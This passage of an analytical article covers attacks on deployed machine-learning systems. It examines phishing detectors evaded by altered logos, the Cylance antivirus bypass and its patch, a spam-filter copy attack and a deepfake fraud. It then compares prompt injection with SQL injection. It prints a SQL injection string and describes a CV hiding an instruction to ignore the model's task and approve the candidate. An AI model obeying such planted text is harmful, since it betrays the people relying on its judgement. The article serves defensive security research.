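1. It compares a picture of the page with stored pictures of famous brands' websites, and computes a confidence score for the page being an imitation.
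2. If the score is high, it blocks the page.
3. If the score is low, it treats the page as an unrelated website and lets it through.
4. If the score is in between, it lets the page through but also sends it to a human analyst.

In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may have failed on many of them without anyone trying to mislead it, although Draganovic and colleagues call these pages "evasions".

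Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive pages that they examined more closely. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives a count for each trick:

| What the page's maker did | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrote the company's name in another style | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped it | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
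| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Four other tricks | 27 |

None of these tricks requires a gradient or any access to the model. The counts add up to 147, presumably because some pages combined several tricks. According to the same record, other parts of the company's system identified the pages that fooled the model.

Attackers used similar tricks in a much larger collection. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran visual detectors on 451,000 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the tidier collections that the detectors' designers had used. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found pages with no logo, pages with no login form, and a page with "facebook" in capitals. They also tested optimised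 perturbations of logos, which fooled even detectors they had not been made for. Criminals' preference for simple tricks therefore doesn't mean that the detectors would withstand more sophisticated attacks.

Phishers can alter a page as much as they like, but it must still convince visitors. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded detection, without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including computing experts, while most people saw through others. The pages that deceive almost everyone are a detector's worst misses, and a count of evasions doesn't show how many of them there are.

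Query counts are also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, rather than the optimisation. If he is right, attackers already invest in variety because defenders look for a shared signature.

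### What the Cylance patch removed

The best-documented repair of a commercial model followed a disclosure on 18 July 2019 by Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney. The disclosure concerned CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that uses a neural network to score files as harmful or harmless. Skylight noticed that the model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program, and strongly favoured one game. An attacker could make a malicious file look harmless by adding a selected list of strings to the end, without rewriting the malware.

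TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's results. The method worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and described three changes:

- the software that extracts features from a file now checks for tampering;
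- the model now detects when certain features have too much influence on the score;
- the features that were easiest to tamper with are gone.

Customers began receiving the patch automatically on 21 July. The company told the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT/CC said it expected the patch to stop Skylight's strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but judged that the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection. It based this judgement on experience with image models, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of a program file restricts an attacker more than that of a picture does.

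In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported the results of a test that the company had requested from SE Labs, an independent testing firm. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and with others that attackers might plausibly try, and the updated product detected every altered file. The patch therefore stopped the known attack and some similar ones. However, Skylight had found its strings by reverse-engineering the old model, and the announcement doesn't describe anyone doing the same to the new one. Without such a test, nobody can tell from the public record whether the weakness is gone. BlackBerry expected people to keep looking for new ways to evade its models.

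### A mail filter, two exercises and a fraud

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, re-examined eight attacks that others had called "real-world", mostly from MITRE ATLAS. One targeted a spam filter made by Proofpoint, which added metadata to the e-mails it processed. The attackers collected this metadata, used it to train a copy of the filter, and designed messages on the copy that also got past the original.

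Raff and colleagues list this among the cases where the company acted after a private report, but they don't say what it did. If Proofpoint only hid the metadata, attackers lost a free source of training data, but the model's weaknesses remained. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low in any case, because the attack did not affect several other parts of the mail system.

Optimised attacks have succeeded against working systems when skilled people attempted them. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team that had the target model and its data prepared adversarial examples offline, tested them through an exposed interface, and then used them successfully on the live service. PromptRiskDB also describes researchers who ran a gradient-based search on a substitute for an antimalware model. Most of the resulting files evaded the real model. Both attacks were exercises,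 as was Skylight's work on Cylance.

Only one of the eight cases was a plain theft. A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals stole people's photographs, animated them with deepfake software so the faces responded as a live person would, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have replaced the face check with in-person registration and a cryptographic key instead of trying to make the model more robust. Their list can't show how common such crimes are because they left out ATLAS cases that relied on human effort alone, the kind that Apruzzese and colleagues found most often.

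### Attacks that leave no record

Surveys of practitioners reveal more about how companies prepare for attacks than about how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Two later studies found that most practitioners did not know about adversarial attacks. When another survey asked practitioners whether they secured their models, some replied, "Why do so?" People who do not know about these attacks are unlikely to recognise one, so a low number of reports from them would be weak evidence that attacks are rare.

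The records over-represent clumsy attacks. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that got past every layer of security at five companies over ten months, but it covers only those that recipients noticed and reported. If staff receive 1,000 crude phishing messages and 1,000 careful ones, and report 30% of the crude ones and 1% of the careful ones, the record will contain 300 crude messages and 10 careful ones. Careful attacks will then make up about 3% of the record, although they were half of the messages received.

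The sample of phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied has a similar gap. It came from pages on which the detector was unsure, so analysts would never have seen a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector gave it a very low score. A finished page also contains no record of how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limit, and they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

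Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly have people carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions, which can reveal attacks that raised no suspicion. If 10,000 randomly chosen inputs contain no attack, the true share is probably below 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). To establish that attacks make up less than one input in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 without finding an attack. Auditors can also miss attacks, because a wrong answer on a slightly altered photograph looks like any other mistake.

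### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the SQL repair

Official bodies have publicly doubted that a complete fix is possible. The CERT Coordination Center wrote in its Cylance note that machine-learning approaches "will remain vulnerable to attacker manipulation". In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article about language models by David C, one of its technical directors. He wrote it because many security specialists assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw that they know how to repair.

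SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose that a shop's website builds its query by pasting in whatever name a customer types:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '…'`

A customer who types Smith sees Smith's orders, but an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark closes the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as an instruction. The rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders.

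A parameterised query fixes this by sending the two parts separately. The website first gives the database the query with a blank in it, which determines what the query will do, and then supplies the typed text as the value for the blank. The database now looks for a customer named `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. This works for every possible input, so the developer doesn't need a list of dangerous ones.

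A language model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter's request and the CV reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can put markers around the CV or train the model to ignore commands inside it. But the markers are only more text, and the training can fail, as it did when adaptive attackers tested such defences.

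David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. In places he makes the stronger claim that the risk can't be mitigated, but his argument doesn't establish this. It shows that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, but a future design might. His history of SQL injection suggests that such a fix could take a long time. Researchers described that flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after years of data leaks.

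### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C advises developers to design the rest of the system on the assumption that there is always a chance the model will follow the wrong person. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with more authority than the people who can mislead it. Ordinary program code, which no prompt can override, should then restrict what the model can do.

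He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads material from someone, its permissions drop to what that person would have. Take an assistant that can read and send its owner's e-mail. Suppose that strangers send it 1,000 messages with planted instructions to forward private files, and that 5% of them work:

| What the assistant may do while reading strangers' mail | Result of the 50 successful attacks |
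|---|---|
| Read all mail and send messages | 50 leaks of private files |
| Write a summary of the stranger's message only | 50 misleading summaries |

The attack success rate is the same in both rows. Reducing it to 1% without changing the permissions would still leave ten leaks. Restricting the permissions means the owner gives up automatic replies to strangers. The restriction must also cover anything the model wrote while reading the message, because a summary can carry the planted instruction into a later step where the model has its full permissions again.

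The evidence for this approach is mostly logical. If a program has no way to send a file, no wording can make it send one, as long as the code enforcing the restriction is correct. Nasr and colleagues noted that their prompt injections would mostly have failed against systems that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The breaches such designs have prevented in the field would be hard to count, because a harmless injection is even less likely than a harmful one to leave a record.

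David C also advises developers to keep full logs. An attacker usually has to refine an injection, so failed attempts to use a tool may appear in the logs before a successful one. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He also warns against products that claim to stop all prompt injection.

Operators of older kinds of model use several layers of defence. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four. The first layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is mostly used. The system also delays its response, so spammers can't easily tell what gave a message away and don't get the quick answers that a query search needs. The researchers say that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and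 only with great effort. Outsiders can't check this claim, and one of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

Cost is another reason why operators leave the model itself as it is. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and let a successful attack cost k times as much as an ordinary mistake. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust one errs no more often under attack than usual, the two cost the same when

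k · p · (A − z) = (1 − p) · z.

When all mistakes do equal harm (k = 1), this reduces to p · A = z. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Bunzel's comparison of published CIFAR-10 networks found an average loss of 7.6 points. Attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs to justify that loss. If they made up one in 100,000, each would have to do about 8,700 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

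Real robust models still fail under many attacks and cost more to train, so the true threshold is higher, though some organisations may reach it. A bank, for example, can often recover money it lent by mistake but not money a fraudster has moved abroad. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build into their own products. They also make an exception for products like Cylance's, which attackers can buy and take apart at home, where the vendor cannot monitor them or limit their queries.
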